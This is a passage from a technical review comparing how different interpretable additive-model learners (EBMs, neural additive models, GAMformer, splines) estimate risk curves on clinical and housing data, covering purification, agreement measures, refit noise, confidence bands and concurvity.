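Some models add terms for pairs of variables, as the EBM software does by default. A pairwise term for age and cancer can also contain an effect of age alone, so the age curve no longer shows the full effect of age. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, give a short example:

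x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2)

Both sides are the same function. On the left, the curve for x₁ slopes upwards, and on the right it slopes downwards.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, define a pure interaction as the part of the outcome's variation that no smaller set of variables can describe. In a table of pairwise effects, this means that every row and every column averages zero, weighted by how common each combination is. Their algorithm, which they call purification, moves everything else out of the table:

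1. Calculate the weighted average of each row, subtract it from that row and add it to the curve of the row's variable.
2. Do the same for the columns.
3. Repeat until all the averages are zero, then move the average of each curve to the intercept.

The last step centres the curves again. No step changes a prediction.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two models both have an intercept of −2.00. Model A has flat curves for age and cancer and a pairwise term that adds 1.00 for patients over 80 with cancer. Model B has an age curve that adds 1.00 for everyone over 80 and a pairwise term that subtracts 1.00 for patients over 80 without cancer. Both models predict −1.00 for patients over 80 with cancer and −2.00 for everyone else, but a reader who compared only the age curves would think the models disagree.

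The table shows the purification of model A, with a quarter of the patients in each of the four combinations. In the last two columns, the first number is for patients without cancer and the second for patients with it.

| After this step | Intercept | Age: under 80, over 80 | Cancer: no, yes | Pair, under 80 | Pair, over 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −2.00 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, +1.00 |
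| Row averages moved | −2.00 | 0, +0.50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −0.50, +0.50 |
| Column averages moved | −2.00 | 0, +0.50 | −0.25, +0.25 | +0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 |
| Curves centred | −1.75 | −0.25, +0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | +0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 |

In model B, the row average for patients over 80 is −0.50. Moving it into the age effect lowers that effect from 1.00 to 0.50, and the two models are then identical.

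The result of purification depends on the weights. If 20% of the patients are over 80 and 10% have cancer, independently of each other, purification gives the age curve a step of 0.10 instead of 0.50. Lengerich and colleagues tried equal weights, the observed frequencies and a mixture of the two on models of death in MIMIC-III. The curve for blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function that appeared in many interactions, changed markedly with purification, and near a value of 50 its shape depended on the weights. The age curve hardly changed in an EBM with pairwise terms, but it changed more in XGBoost with trees of depth two, because XGBoost does not fit single-variable effects first. Two purified models are comparable only if the analyst used the same weights for both, preferably the observed frequencies.

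For correlated variables, the algorithm needs several passes, but Lengerich and colleagues prove that it converges quickly. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) proves that the purified form is unique and stable if every combination of values within the variables' ranges has a probability density above some minimum. Patient records violate this condition because, for example, diastolic pressure cannot exceed systolic pressure. Earlier results guarantee uniqueness under milder conditions, so purification does not necessarily fail, but its answer may be unstable when some combinations are nearly absent from the data.

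According to Van Ness and colleagues, EBM fitting already includes purification. Purification can make the curves more jagged by moving irregularities into them from the pairwise terms. When comparing learners, it is simpler to fit new models without pairwise terms and purify only existing models that include them.

### Four measures of agreement

Let a(x) and b(x) be two learners' centred curves for the same variable, and let xᵢ be patient i's value for that variable. Four numbers describe how the curves differ.

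- **Mean absolute difference:** D = (1/n) Σᵢ |a(xᵢ) − b(xᵢ)|, in log-odds.
- **Rank correlation:** ρ is the correlation between the ranks of a(xᵢ) and the ranks of b(xᵢ) over all patients. It is 1 if both curves put the patients in the same order.
- **Agreement on direction:** S is the share of patients for whom a(xᵢ) and b(xᵢ) have the same sign, so that both models place the patient above or below average risk on this variable.
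- **Amplitude ratio:** R = Σᵢ |a(xᵢ)| / Σᵢ |b(xᵢ)|.

Because D averages over patients, common values count more than rare ones. Chang and colleagues used the same kind of absolute difference to compare fitted curves with known ones, then rescaled it so that the worst learner on each dataset scored 0 and the best 100. The rescaled score is useful for ranking learners, but it doesn't show whether the best and worst are 0.02 or 0.5 log-odds apart, so the original log-odds are more informative for comparing curves.

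Zhang and colleagues describe the sums in R as the usual measure of a variable's importance in a NAM. The height between a curve's lowest and highest points would be a poor substitute because it often depends on a few patients at the extremes.

This example has three invented age curves.

| Age | Share of patients | Learner A | Learner B | Learner C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 20% | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
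| 50–64 | 20% | −0.30 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| 65–74 | 30% | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| 75–84 | 20% | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| 85 and over | 10% | +0.70 | +0.35 | +0.70 |

For A and B, D = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.18. The other measures are calculated in the same way.

| Comparison | D | ρ | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0.18 | 1.00 | 100% | 2.0 |
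| A with C | 0.18 | 0.81 | 50% | 1.0 |

A and B have a perfect rank correlation and give every patient's effect the same direction, but A's effects are all twice as large as B's. For a patient under 50 with a risk of 5%, changing the age to 85 or over raises the risk to 16% in model A and 9% in model B. A and C differ by the same average amount as A and B, and they have the same amplitude as each other, but they differ on who is at higher risk in middle age. Neither D nor ρ alone properly distinguishes these two situations.

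Each measure has limitations. D can miss a large difference that affects few patients. If only one curve has a jump of 0.60 at very high blood pressure, and one patient in 500 has such a value, the jump adds 0.0012 to D. Calculating D separately for the lowest and highest 5% of values helps detect such differences. For a yes-or-no variable such as cancer, ρ is always 1 or −1. If a curve is almost flat, its ranks are mostly noise, and S can be low because tiny contributions fall on either side of zero. Comparing how much each curve changes between two clinically meaningful values, such as ages 60 and 80, avoids that problem and does not depend on centring.

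The comparison should also include each patient's total log-odds under each model. If the age and cancer curves both differ clearly between two models but the totals barely differ, the differences cancel out, and the models probably divide a shared effect differently. If the totals differ as well, the models predict different risks for the same patients, even though their overall accuracy is similar.

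### Drawing the curves on one axis

Plotting software often scales the vertical axis to fit each curve. If learners A and B were plotted this way in separate panels, their curves would look identical, and only the numbers on the axis would show the factor of two between them. This scaling can also make a variable with an effect of 0.03 look as large as one with an effect of 1.5.

All learners' curves for a variable therefore belong on the same log-odds axis, preferably with the same range for every variable. Chang and colleagues repeated the EBM curve in every panel as a fixed reference. Bouchiat and colleagues drew a histogram of the patients' values behind each curve, which shows whether a visible difference affects many patients or almost none.

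### Refit noise

A difference of 0.18 between two learners' curves means little if refitting one of the learners changes its own curve by 0.17. To measure this refit noise, an analyst can repeat each learner's entire fit, including the tuning, on many bootstrap samples (n patients chosen at random with replacement) and centre each new curve on the original patients.

Changing only the random seed is not enough to measure the noise in a learner's curves. It shows how much a NAM depends on its starting weights, but FLAM would return exactly the same curve every time and appear to have no noise. Repeated random splits also understate the noise, because any two training sets that each contain a random 70% of the patients share about 70% of their members. The error bars on an EBM plot don't measure this noise either, because they show the spread between outer bags rather than how much the average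 curve would change with new patients.

Bootstrap samples contain many patients more than once, which can be a problem for learners that hold out patients to decide when to stop training. If one copy of a patient is in the training set and another is held out, the held-out error is too low and training may run too long. All copies of a patient should go into the same set.

Let aᵣ be learner A's curve from bootstrap sample r, and D(a, b) the mean absolute difference from above. Two averages over all pairs of different samples r and s are useful:

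refit noise of A = average of D(aᵣ, aₛ)

difference between A and B = average of D(aᵣ, bₛ)

If both learners varied around the same curve, the second number would fall roughly between the refit noise of A and that of B. If the refit noise is 0.06 for A and 0.09 for B, it does not by itself explain a difference of 0.18. The differences aᵣ(x) − bᵣ(x) between curves fitted to the same bootstrap sample, calculated at each value x, show where along the curve the learners differ. If a range containing 95% of these differences excludes zero, that is evidence of a systematic difference at that value. With many variables and many values, some ranges will exclude zero by chance.

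Park and colleagues use a relative measure of refit noise. They fit a learner to ten random training sets and calculate

(1/n) Σᵢ [ Σᵣ (fᵣ(xᵢ) − f̄(xᵢ))² / Σᵣ fᵣ(xᵢ)² ]

where f̄ is the average of the ten curves. The score is 0 if the ten curves are identical and 1 if they average to zero everywhere. Averaged over the variables, it ranged from 0.013 to 0.076 for NAMs on nine datasets, none of them clinical. On one of these, a dataset of Californian house prices, a NAM scored 0.045, a spline GAM 0.033 and the neural network that Park and colleagues propose 0.012. Different learners therefore need their own noise estimates.

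A relative score magnifies variation where a curve is close to zero. If the refits vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 around a height of 0.50, that point contributes about 0.01 to the score. The same variation around a height of 0.02 contributes 0.86. A variable with a weak effect can therefore score poorly even if its curve never moves by a clinically important amount.

### Confidence bands for EBMs

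Repeating a fit a hundred times is slow, and the bootstrap has no proven guarantee for EBMs. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* derives confidence bands from a single fit of its tree-averaging EBM. After enough rounds, the height of a curve at x approaches a weighted sum of the patients' outcomes, Σᵢ rᵢ(x)yᵢ, where the weights r depend on how often a patient shares a tree's group with the value x. If the outcomes contain independent noise with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the curve is

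σ √(Σᵢ rᵢ(x)²)

The normal approximation holds for each centred curve as well as for the predictions, so in large samples the curve plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% band. In some versions the averaging shrinks the curve by a known factor, so the curve and its standard error must first be scaled back up. The standard error falls with the cube root of the number of patients, so halving the band's width takes eight times as many patients.

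The band has to be √2 times as wide to show where the curve of a new model fitted to an independent dataset would lie, because both curves then contain noise. This wider band is the closest match to refit noise.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The true outcome is a sum of one curve per variable plus noise, and the noise has the same variance for all patients.
- The true curves have limited slopes, which excludes sudden jumps.
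- The splits of the trees do not depend on the outcomes that determine the trees' values, and after some round the algorithm stops adapting the splits to the data.
- The variables do not overlap too much. A milder alternative to the no-overlap condition described earlier lets any two variables' smoothing patterns overlap by less than 1/(p − 1), where 1 is the upper limit and p is the number of variables. For the 17 variables of MIMIC-II, that is 1/16.

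The first assumption rules out most clinical risk models because they predict yes-or-no outcomes. The variance of such an outcome is p(1 − p), where p is now the patient's risk, so it rises from about 0.05 at a risk of 5% to 0.25 at 50%. The paper leaves these outcomes to future work. The result also does not apply to the standard EBM. A treatment threshold that causes a real jump in risk would violate the second assumption.

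In a simulation with 1,000 cases and five variables, the paper's 95% intervals contained the target 95% of the time, while intervals from a bootstrapped standard EBM contained it only 29% of the time. The EBM's typical prediction error stayed between 0.51 and 0.58 as the number of variables rose from five to twenty, which suggests that most of the error was random noise in the individual outcomes. If the simulation counted how often the intervals contained those outcomes, the 29% figure does not show that bootstrap bands around curves are unreliable, because such bands are not meant to cover that noise.

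### Bayesian neural additive models

Bouchiat and colleagues calculate a distribution over the network weights that are plausible given the data, instead of plotting the spread of a NAM ensemble. They use the Laplace approximation, a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, whose width depends on how quickly the fit worsens when the weights change. This gives a standard deviation for every point on every curve. On MIMIC-III, the resulting bands were wider where there were fewer patients.

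The Bayesian NAM also learns a separate penalty for each variable, which can reduce that variable's curve to zero. Low bicarbonate and a high anion gap (a measure calculated partly from bicarbonate) both indicate acidic blood, but the model assigned the whole effect to the anion gap and none to bicarbonate.

The approximation treats the curves as independent, so the bands do not show that another division between them was possible. Bouchiat and colleagues explain this choice with two numbers, b₁ and b₂. According to the data, the sum is about 20, and a weak penalty favours small values, so the best estimate is about 10 for each. Raising b₁ by 3 and lowering b₂ by 3 leaves the sum unchanged, so each number is very uncertain. With a standard error of 1 for the sum and their penalty of 0.01, the standard deviation of b₁ is about 7, but only about 1 if b₂ is fixed at its estimate.

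Bouchiat and colleagues use the narrower kind of band to show uncertainty about a curve's shape without the meaningless vertical shifts that centring removes. When variables are correlated, however, this band also omits trade-offs between the curves' shapes. For example, the band around the anion gap curve shows how uncertain that curve is if the bicarbonate curve stays fixed. They acknowledge that the true distribution may contain strong dependence between curves.

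Later work refines the bands without changing this. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* applies the Laplace approximation to the last layer of each network in an ensemble and adds the variation between the ensemble's members, so the bands include the effect of random initialization. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) reports better uncertainty estimates for the predictions of its Bayesian model than for those of an ordinary NAM. Good scores on predictions do not validate the bands around the curves, because models that divide an effect differently can predict equally well.

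### Why one learner's band does not cover another learner's curve

A learner's error at a value x has two parts. Let f̂(x) be its fitted curve, f̄(x) the average of its curves over many possible samples of patients, and f\*(x) the additive target. Then

f̂(x) − f\*(x) = [f̂(x) − f̄(x)] + [f̄(x) − f\*(x)]

The first bracket is noise, which a bootstrap can estimate. The second is bias, the error that remains when the noise averages out. Bias comes largely from the learner's built-in assumptions and is much the same in every refit, so the spread of the refits does not reveal it. The difference between two learners' curves contains the noise from both learners and the difference between their biases.

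Suppose risk jumps by 0.60 at a certain blood pressure. A spline turns the jump into a slope, so just above the threshold its curve has risen by only 0.35. Because the spline smooths the jump in every bootstrap sample, its band there might run from 0.30 to 0.40, while a boosted tree model's might run from 0.50 to 0.66. Neither band contains the other model's curve, and the spline's band does not contain the true value of 0.60. More patients would narrow both bands, and if the biases shrink more slowly than the noise, the gap between the bands grows relative to their width.

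The same happens with correlated variables. A greedy learner that assigns a shared effect to the stronger variable will probably do so in most bootstrap samples, so its bands are narrow around that division. The bands reflect refits of one algorithm, whereas the Rashomon set contains all models of nearly equal accuracy, including those that divide the effect differently.

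## What comparisons on clinical data have found

The error band around one learner's curve does not account for differences between learners, so the only way to find out whether learners agree is to fit several to the same patients. Few researchers have done this with clinical data, and most of those who have compared the curves by eye.

### Near-equal accuracy, different curves

Chang and colleagues made the broadest comparison. Six of their ten datasets are medical: the four large collections listed earlier and two small ones, Breast (569 cases; the outcome is a cancer classification) and Heart (457 patients; the outcome is heart disease). The table gives AUCs averaged over five random splits. XGBoost here means XGBoost with depth-one trees.

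| Dataset | EBM | XGBoost | FLAM | Spline | EBM-BF | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Heart | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.838 | 0.869 | 0.854 |
| MIMIC-II | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.834 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.793 | 0.860 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.812 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.814 | 0.807 | 0.785 | 0.807 |
| Pneumonia | 0.853 | 0.850 | 0.853 | 0.852 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.845 |
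| SUPPORT2 | 0.813 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.803 | 0.824 |

On the four large datasets, the AUCs of the EBM, XGBoost, FLAM and the spline GAM differ by at most 0.007. A single learner's AUC has a standard deviation of 0.004 to 0.011 across splits, so these gaps are a poor basis for choosing between learners. On Heart, each test set has only about 70 patients and the standard deviation is around 0.06, so logistic regression's first place there is weak evidence that it predicts better.

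On MIMIC-II, the random forest beats the best additive model by 0.025. Risk in these patients probably depends on interactions between variables, which a sum of single-variable curves cannot represent, so even a learner that recovered the additive target perfectly would describe that risk incompletely.

The curves differ far more than the AUCs. Chang and colleagues plotted nine learners' curves for MIMIC-II, and the boosted trees' blood pressure curves, for example, have dips that the spline's and FLAM's lack. They mostly describe such differences in words, which is too imprecise. In one passage they are surprised at how different the XGBoost and EBM curves can be on this dataset, and in another they leave out XGBoost's curves for the same dataset because those curves resemble the EBM's. Both statements may be true of different variables, but a mean absolute difference in log-odds would have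 shown how much the curves differ.

They estimated bias on the real outcomes by training each learner five times on random halves of the training data, averaging the five models' predictions and measuring the loss of the average. Averaging removes much of the refit noise, so the remaining loss comes mostly from bias and from randomness in the outcomes, which is the same for every learner. Across the ten datasets, XGBoost had the lowest bias and FLAM the next lowest, but both varied more between refits than the EBM and the spline.

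This measure concerns predictions, however, so it can't distinguish between two models that divide an effect differently between correlated variables.

### Recovering known curves

Chang and colleagues tested the curves themselves using artificial outcomes with known curves. They generated these outcomes from five types of model fitted to the real data (an EBM, XGBoost, a spline GAM, FLAM and logistic regression). They did this for six real datasets, five of them medical, which gave thirty artificial datasets.

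Within each artificial dataset, the learner with the largest error in its curves scores 0, the one with the smallest scores 100, and the rest fall in between in proportion to their errors. Each learner's final score on a real dataset is its lowest score across the five generators. These are the results for the medical data:

| Dataset | EBM | XGBoost | FLAM | Spline | EBM-BF | Logistic regression |
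|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0 | 30.3 | 22.9 | 13.3 | 21.2 | 42.5 |
| Heart | 68.7 | 68.2 | 86.9 | 69.7 | 24.8 | 52.4 |
| MIMIC-II | 61.2 | 73.9 | 62.9 | 72.7 | 52.6 | 0 |
| MIMIC-III | 45.3 | 70.1 | 65.2 | 51.2 | 37.0 | 27.0 |
| Pneumonia | 40.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |

In the pneumonia row, the spline's AUC on the real outcomes is only 0.001 below FLAM's, but its recovery score is 3.6, compared with 64.4 for FLAM. For at least one generator, the spline's curves were almost as far from the truth as those of the worst learner.

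The score doesn't show how large the error is. If the best learner's average error were 0.10 log-odds and the worst learner's 0.20, a score of 3.6 would mean an error of 0.196, which could matter to a doctor. If the best and worst errors were 0.010 and 0.020, the same score would mean an error of 0.0196, which would be too small to notice on a plot.

Each learner's score also depends on which others it is compared with. The full comparison had eight learners, including two deliberately crude ones. One of these replaces each value with the average outcome of patients with similar values and then runs a logistic regression. It scored 0 on Heart. Including a very poor learner raises the other learners' scores, so the high scores in the Heart row aren't evidence that the learners recovered those curves better than the ones for Breast.

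Learners did best on data generated by the same type of model. The spline closely recovered a blood pressure curve generated by another spline but did poorly on one generated by FLAM, while FLAM showed the opposite pattern. Chang and colleagues therefore use the worst score instead of the average, since nobody knows which kind of curve real patients follow. But a single unfavourable generator then determines the result. Three of the five generators (the EBM, XGBoost and FLAM) produce steps, so the spline had more chances to score badly than the learners that fit steps.

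Averaged over all six datasets, FLAM scored 53.8, XGBoost 52.2, the EBM 38.1 and the spline 35.1. Chang and colleagues still rank the EBM first overall because they add up ranks on six properties, including accuracy, the use of many variables and the detection of anomalies. On recovery alone, they rank the EBM level with the spline, behind FLAM and XGBoost. For someone who mainly wants the right curves, the recovery results are more relevant than the overall ranking.

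They also checked how misleading it is to choose a learner by its accuracy. For each artificial dataset, they counted how many places lower a learner ranked on recovery than on AUC, using zero if it did not rank lower. The spline dropped 1.22 places on average and the EBM 0.47. The spline dropped most when the true curves were jumpy.

All the true curves in this test come from additive models, so it doesn't show what happens when the data contain interactions, as MIMIC-II seems to. The true curves also contain noise from the fits that produced them, so a curve generated by boosted trees may have small steps that real risk would not have. The spline results come from only one package, pyGAM. Chang and colleagues also tried mgcv, a standard R package, but it was unstable on two of the datasets.

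### GAMformer and the EBM on intensive-care patients

Mueller and colleagues compared GAMformer with an EBM on MIMIC-II. They fitted each learner, without interactions, to 30 random samples of 10,000 patients. Any two samples share about 41% of their patients, so the spread of the 30 curves somewhat understates how much the curves would vary across independent samples.

The two learners agree on the main trends. In both models, risk rises with age, is higher at very low and very high heart rates than in between, and falls as the patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, improves. Mueller and colleagues give no numerical measure of agreement, and they draw each pair of curves with two vertical axes, one for each learner. The axis labels show what the overlaid curves hide:

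| Variable | GAMformer's axis | EBM's axis |
|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.5 to 1.0 | −1 to 1 |
| Coma score | −0.2 to 0.4 | −0.50 to 0.25 |
| Heart rate | −0.2 to 0.4 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 2 |
| Metastatic cancer | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| AIDS | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

For blood pressure and heart rate, the longer axis may be due to a few patients with extreme values. Extreme values can't explain the difference for metastatic cancer and AIDS, which each have only two possible values. If the curves roughly fill their axes, having metastatic cancer changes the odds of death by a factor of about 1.1 in GAMformer and about 2.7 in the EBM.

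GAMformer calculates a separate curve for each outcome, here death and survival, and the log-odds are the difference between the two. If the plots show only one curve, the real effects might be about twice as large as they appear, which could explain a small part of the tenfold gap.

Another possible cause is pretraining. GAMformer was pretrained on tables of 500 rows, where flattened curves often predict better than curves that follow the data closely. It may still flatten curves when given data on 10,000 patients. Mueller and colleagues also note differences for several categorical variables, which they were still investigating.

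GAMformer and the EBM also differed in accuracy. Mueller and colleagues plot the AUCs for MIMIC-II, MIMIC-III and SUPPORT2 but don't report the values. GAMformer improves little beyond about 1,000 patients, so the EBM is more accurate at the 10,000 used for the published curves.

GAMformer's lower accuracy does little to weaken the agreement on trends, since a less accurate model can still get the direction of an effect right. It matters more for the amplitudes, because GAMformer's effects may be small only because it failed to pick up some of the signal. A smaller cohort would be a fairer test, since GAMformer ranked above an EBM without interactions on 30 public datasets with up to 2,000 rows.

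It would also need the log loss, because Mueller and colleagues report only the AUC for classification, which would not show whether GAMformer flattens all its curves.

### A neural additive model on the same database

The *Supplementary Material for Neural Additive Models* describes the curves of a third kind of learner, the neural additive model (NAM), on MIMIC-II. The NAM's predicted risk is lowest at heart rates of 60 to 80 and rises at rates above 100. It falls steadily as the coma score improves. The curve for type of admission is flat, and it is also small in the other two models, where its axis labels stay within 0.1 of zero. Three very different algorithms therefore agree on these points.

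The NAM's predicted risk rises fastest with age after 80, whereas Mueller and colleagues describe GAMformer's age curve as levelling off among the oldest patients. The two models would therefore give different estimates of how much riskier intensive care is at 90 than at 80. GAMformer's tendency to produce smooth curves may contribute to this difference, but the two models were also trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learner.

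The estimated effect of AIDS shows why amplitude matters for safety. The NAM assigns patients with AIDS a lower risk of death than other patients. Doctors told the researchers that this is probably correct, because AIDS is a relatively treatable reason for admission to intensive care. As with asthma, the effect reflects who gets admitted, not protection from the disease itself. A doctor could easily spot and question an effect of the size that the EBM's axis suggests, but would probably overlook one of the size on GAMformer's axis.

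### Agreement in the California housing data

The best evidence that different learners can find the same curves comes from outside medicine. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, fitted additive models to 20,433 Californian districts, with eight variables and the median house value as the outcome. He used four kinds of learner:

- a NAM
- backfitting with a small neural network for each variable
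- a single network, evaluated for one variable at a time with all the others held at their averages
- an average of several boosted models with depth-one trees

He centred the curves and overlaid them. The curves for median income coincide over the full range. Those for house age, latitude and longitude coincide wherever there are many districts, including at several peaks in the two geographic curves. The curves differ mainly at extreme values that few districts have.

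Di Cecco argues that the additive target is unique, so every sufficiently flexible learner should reach it with enough data and training. Di Cecco therefore concludes that if two independent procedures disagree about a curve where data are plentiful, at least one has not converged.

His own accuracy figures suggest that convergence is not the whole explanation. The tree model had a mean squared error of 0.338, and the three neural models had 0.376 to 0.388. For any additive model f, the definition of the additive target f\* implies that

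error of f = error of f\* + average of (f − f\*)²

The target's error cannot be larger than the tree model's, so apart from sampling noise, even the best neural model must have an average squared distance of at least 0.376 − 0.338 = 0.038 from the target. House values are in units of $100,000, so this is a typical difference of at least $19,500 per district. Small differences between curves that look the same on a plot can add up to this much.

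Di Cecco attributes the tree model's advantage to sharp boundaries in the data, which the tree model's step functions fit easily and smooth networks do not. To test this, he trained a network on the tree model's predictions instead of the real house values, and it did slightly worse than one trained on the real values. If the network had only lacked information, the predictions should have helped. Two fully trained learners can therefore still differ because of their inductive biases.

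Di Cecco adds a caveat about correlated variables, such as the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms, which have a correlation above 0.8. A learner can add a function of rooms to the rooms curve and subtract the best bedrooms-based prediction of that function from the bedrooms curve, and the model's predictions hardly change. Two fully converged learners can therefore disagree even where data are plentiful. Di Cecco also acknowledges that agreement between learners may partly reflect a shared preference for smooth curves. His rule is safest for a variable that other variables cannot predict well, which excludes many laboratory values and vital signs.

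Mueller and colleagues also compared GAMformer with an EBM on Californian housing data, where the models agreed less closely. Both found the price peaks around San Francisco and Los Angeles, but the axis labels for the total number of rooms run from −$20,000 to $20,000 for GAMformer and from −$100,000 to $50,000 for the EBM. GAMformer's typical error was also 18% larger, at about $68,200 against $58,000. The agreement that Di Cecco found therefore depends on the learners compared as well as on the housing data.

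Di Cecco used three clinical datasets only to compare accuracy. They cover 442 patients with diabetes, 768 people tested for diabetes and 303 patients examined for heart disease. On the last two, the additive models had clearly lower log losses than an unrestricted neural network, but he could not distinguish the additive models' losses from one another. The tree model ranked last on one of these two datasets with three random seeds and nominally first with ten. He leaves intensive-care data to a later study, so his finding about agreement has not been tested on patient data.

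### Curve stability in a diabetes cohort

Rong, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-constrained neural additive modeling for hypoglycemia risk stratification in older adults*, measured the stability of clinical curves. They studied 2,603 patients with type 2 diabetes. The outcome was a recorded history of hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar), which 15% of the patients had. They compared an EBM with a NAM that had a smoothness penalty and three constraints. The constraints kept the NAM's predicted risk from falling with age or with the duration of diabetes, and from rising with age at diagnosis.

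The constrained NAM and the EBM were about equally accurate. On 261 test patients, 39 of whom had the outcome, the constrained NAM had an AUC of 0.735, the EBM 0.732 and logistic regression 0.730.

In their supplement, Rong and colleagues report how similar each learner's curves were across five overlapping training sets, measured by the average correlation between pairs of curves from the same learner.

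| Variable | Constrained NAM | EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Age at diagnosis | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Body mass index | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Duration of diabetes | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HbA1c (long-term blood sugar) | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Neither learner is consistently more stable. Constraining the age curve to only rise did not make it especially stable, since it may still rise in different places from one refit to the next. For body mass index, each learner's refits correlate at only 0.68. If the NAM and the EBM produced different curves for this variable, refit noise alone might explain the difference.

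These correlations probably make the curves look more stable than they are, because any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share 75% of their patients, and because correlation ignores differences in amplitude. The supplement shows the two learners' curves side by side but does not quantify their agreement.

Three of the variables create a further problem. Apart from rounding and errors in the records, the duration of diabetes equals age minus age at diagnosis. For any number c,

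c × age − c × age at diagnosis − c × duration = 0

A model can therefore add a slope of c to its age curve and subtract the same slope from the other two curves without changing any prediction. The three constraints limit c but don't determine it. A high correlation between refits of one learner may only show that it produces the same arbitrary value of c each time.

The constraints also produce different curves at similar accuracy. Without them or the smoothness penalty, the NAM's curve for age at diagnosis moved in the medically unexpected direction at 24% of the points checked. With both, it did so at none of them, by design. The test AUC was 0.731 without both and 0.739 with both, but 39 cases are too few to establish a difference.

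According to *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026), no earlier work had formally quantified the structural stability of transparent models, although the relative score that Park and colleagues use for neural networks comes close.

### Judging curves by medical knowledge

Some researchers compare the curves with what doctors already know. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care*, did this for several GAMs that predicted death and length of stay from MIMIC data. The AUCs of their interpretable models were 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points below those of the best black-box models, even when the interpretable models used only 2.2% of the available variables.

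Doctors can use medical knowledge to spot an implausible curve, but rarely to choose between two plausible ones. For example, they know that risk rises with age, but both a gentle slope and a steep climb after 80 are consistent with this. A model with very few variables also estimates a different additive function from the full model, so their curves need not match.

Another difficulty with clinical data is that nobody knows how much detail the true curve has. *DNAMite* (2024) compares curves for body mass index from several neural additive models of heart failure. Two existing models, DyS and CoxNAM, produced curves that the paper describes as too smooth. DNAMite's curve was too jagged without its smoothing step and showed moderate detail with it. The same pattern had appeared on synthetic data, where the true curve was known.

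The models also estimate different quantities, so some of the visible difference between their curves would remain even if each model estimated its own quantity perfectly. DNAMite's curve shows the risk of developing heart failure within five years, DyS's curve shows the risk of developing it at the five-year point, and CoxNAM's curve shows a hazard (a rate of new cases) that does not depend on time.

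### Why the findings conflict

Chang and colleagues found clearly different curves in hospital data, and Di Cecco found nearly identical ones in housing data. The amount of information in the data probably explains much of this. Take the 2% of pneumonia patients in a narrow age range. In a training set of 9,939 patients, that is about 199 people and 22 deaths. If a learner estimated their log-odds from these patients alone, the standard error would be

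1 / √(199 × 0.109 × 0.891) = 0.23

The age curve that Caruana and colleagues fitted to these records rises by about 0.62 from the youngest patients to those aged 86, so the standard error is more than a third of that rise. In the housing data, 2% of the training set is about 327 districts. With a typical prediction error of $61,000, the standard error is $3,400, less than 2% of the income curve's range of over $200,000.

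Learners reduce these errors by using information from neighbouring values, but they do so differently. The housing data require little of this information, so these differences have little effect on the curves. The pneumonia data require much more, so the differences have a larger effect. The pneumonia data also have 46 variables instead of eight, so there are more ways to divide an effect among variables.

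The findings also depend on which learners were compared. Three of Di Cecco's four were neural networks that he trained in similar ways, and he did not include a penalised spline or a model like FLAM, which tends to fit a few flat steps. Chang and colleagues deliberately chose learners with contrasting inductive biases, and they coded categorical variables differently for the EBM than for most of the others.

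Models that share a broad label such as "neural" or "spline" can also differ in settings that affect the shapes they learn. According to *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, boosted trees can find discontinuities that splines and neural networks miss. But the NAM trained on MIMIC-II showed dips at the same blood pressure thresholds as the EBM. That NAM used ExU units, which Agarwal and colleagues designed to fit jumps, and a NAM with ordinary ReLU units might well have smoothed the dips away.

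Finally, the researchers mean different things by agreement. On MIMIC-II, GAMformer and the EBM agree on whether risk rises with age, but not on how much metastatic cancer adds to a patient's risk. Chang and colleagues, Mueller and colleagues, and Rong and colleagues all plotted different learners' curves for the same patients, but none reported the difference between two learners in log-odds on the real outcomes. Without that number and a measure of how much each learner's curves vary between refits, we cannot tell how much of the visible disagreement is systematic.

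## Correlated predictors: why equally accurate models divide an effect differently

Hospital records contain many variables that carry nearly the same information, such as two blood tests of kidney function. The data determine the combined effect of two such variables well but provide little evidence about how to divide it between their curves, so different learners divide it differently.

### Concurvity

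Zhang and colleagues define concurvity as a situation in which a function of one variable is approximately a sum of functions of the others:

hᵢ(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ≠ᵢ hⱼ(xⱼ)

A model can then add any multiple Δ of hᵢ to the curve for variable i and subtract the same multiple of the other functions from the other curves:

f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ) ≈ [fᵢ(xᵢ) + Δhᵢ(xᵢ)] + Σⱼ≠ᵢ [fⱼ(xⱼ) − Δhⱼ(xⱼ)]

The curves change shape, but the predictions hardly change.

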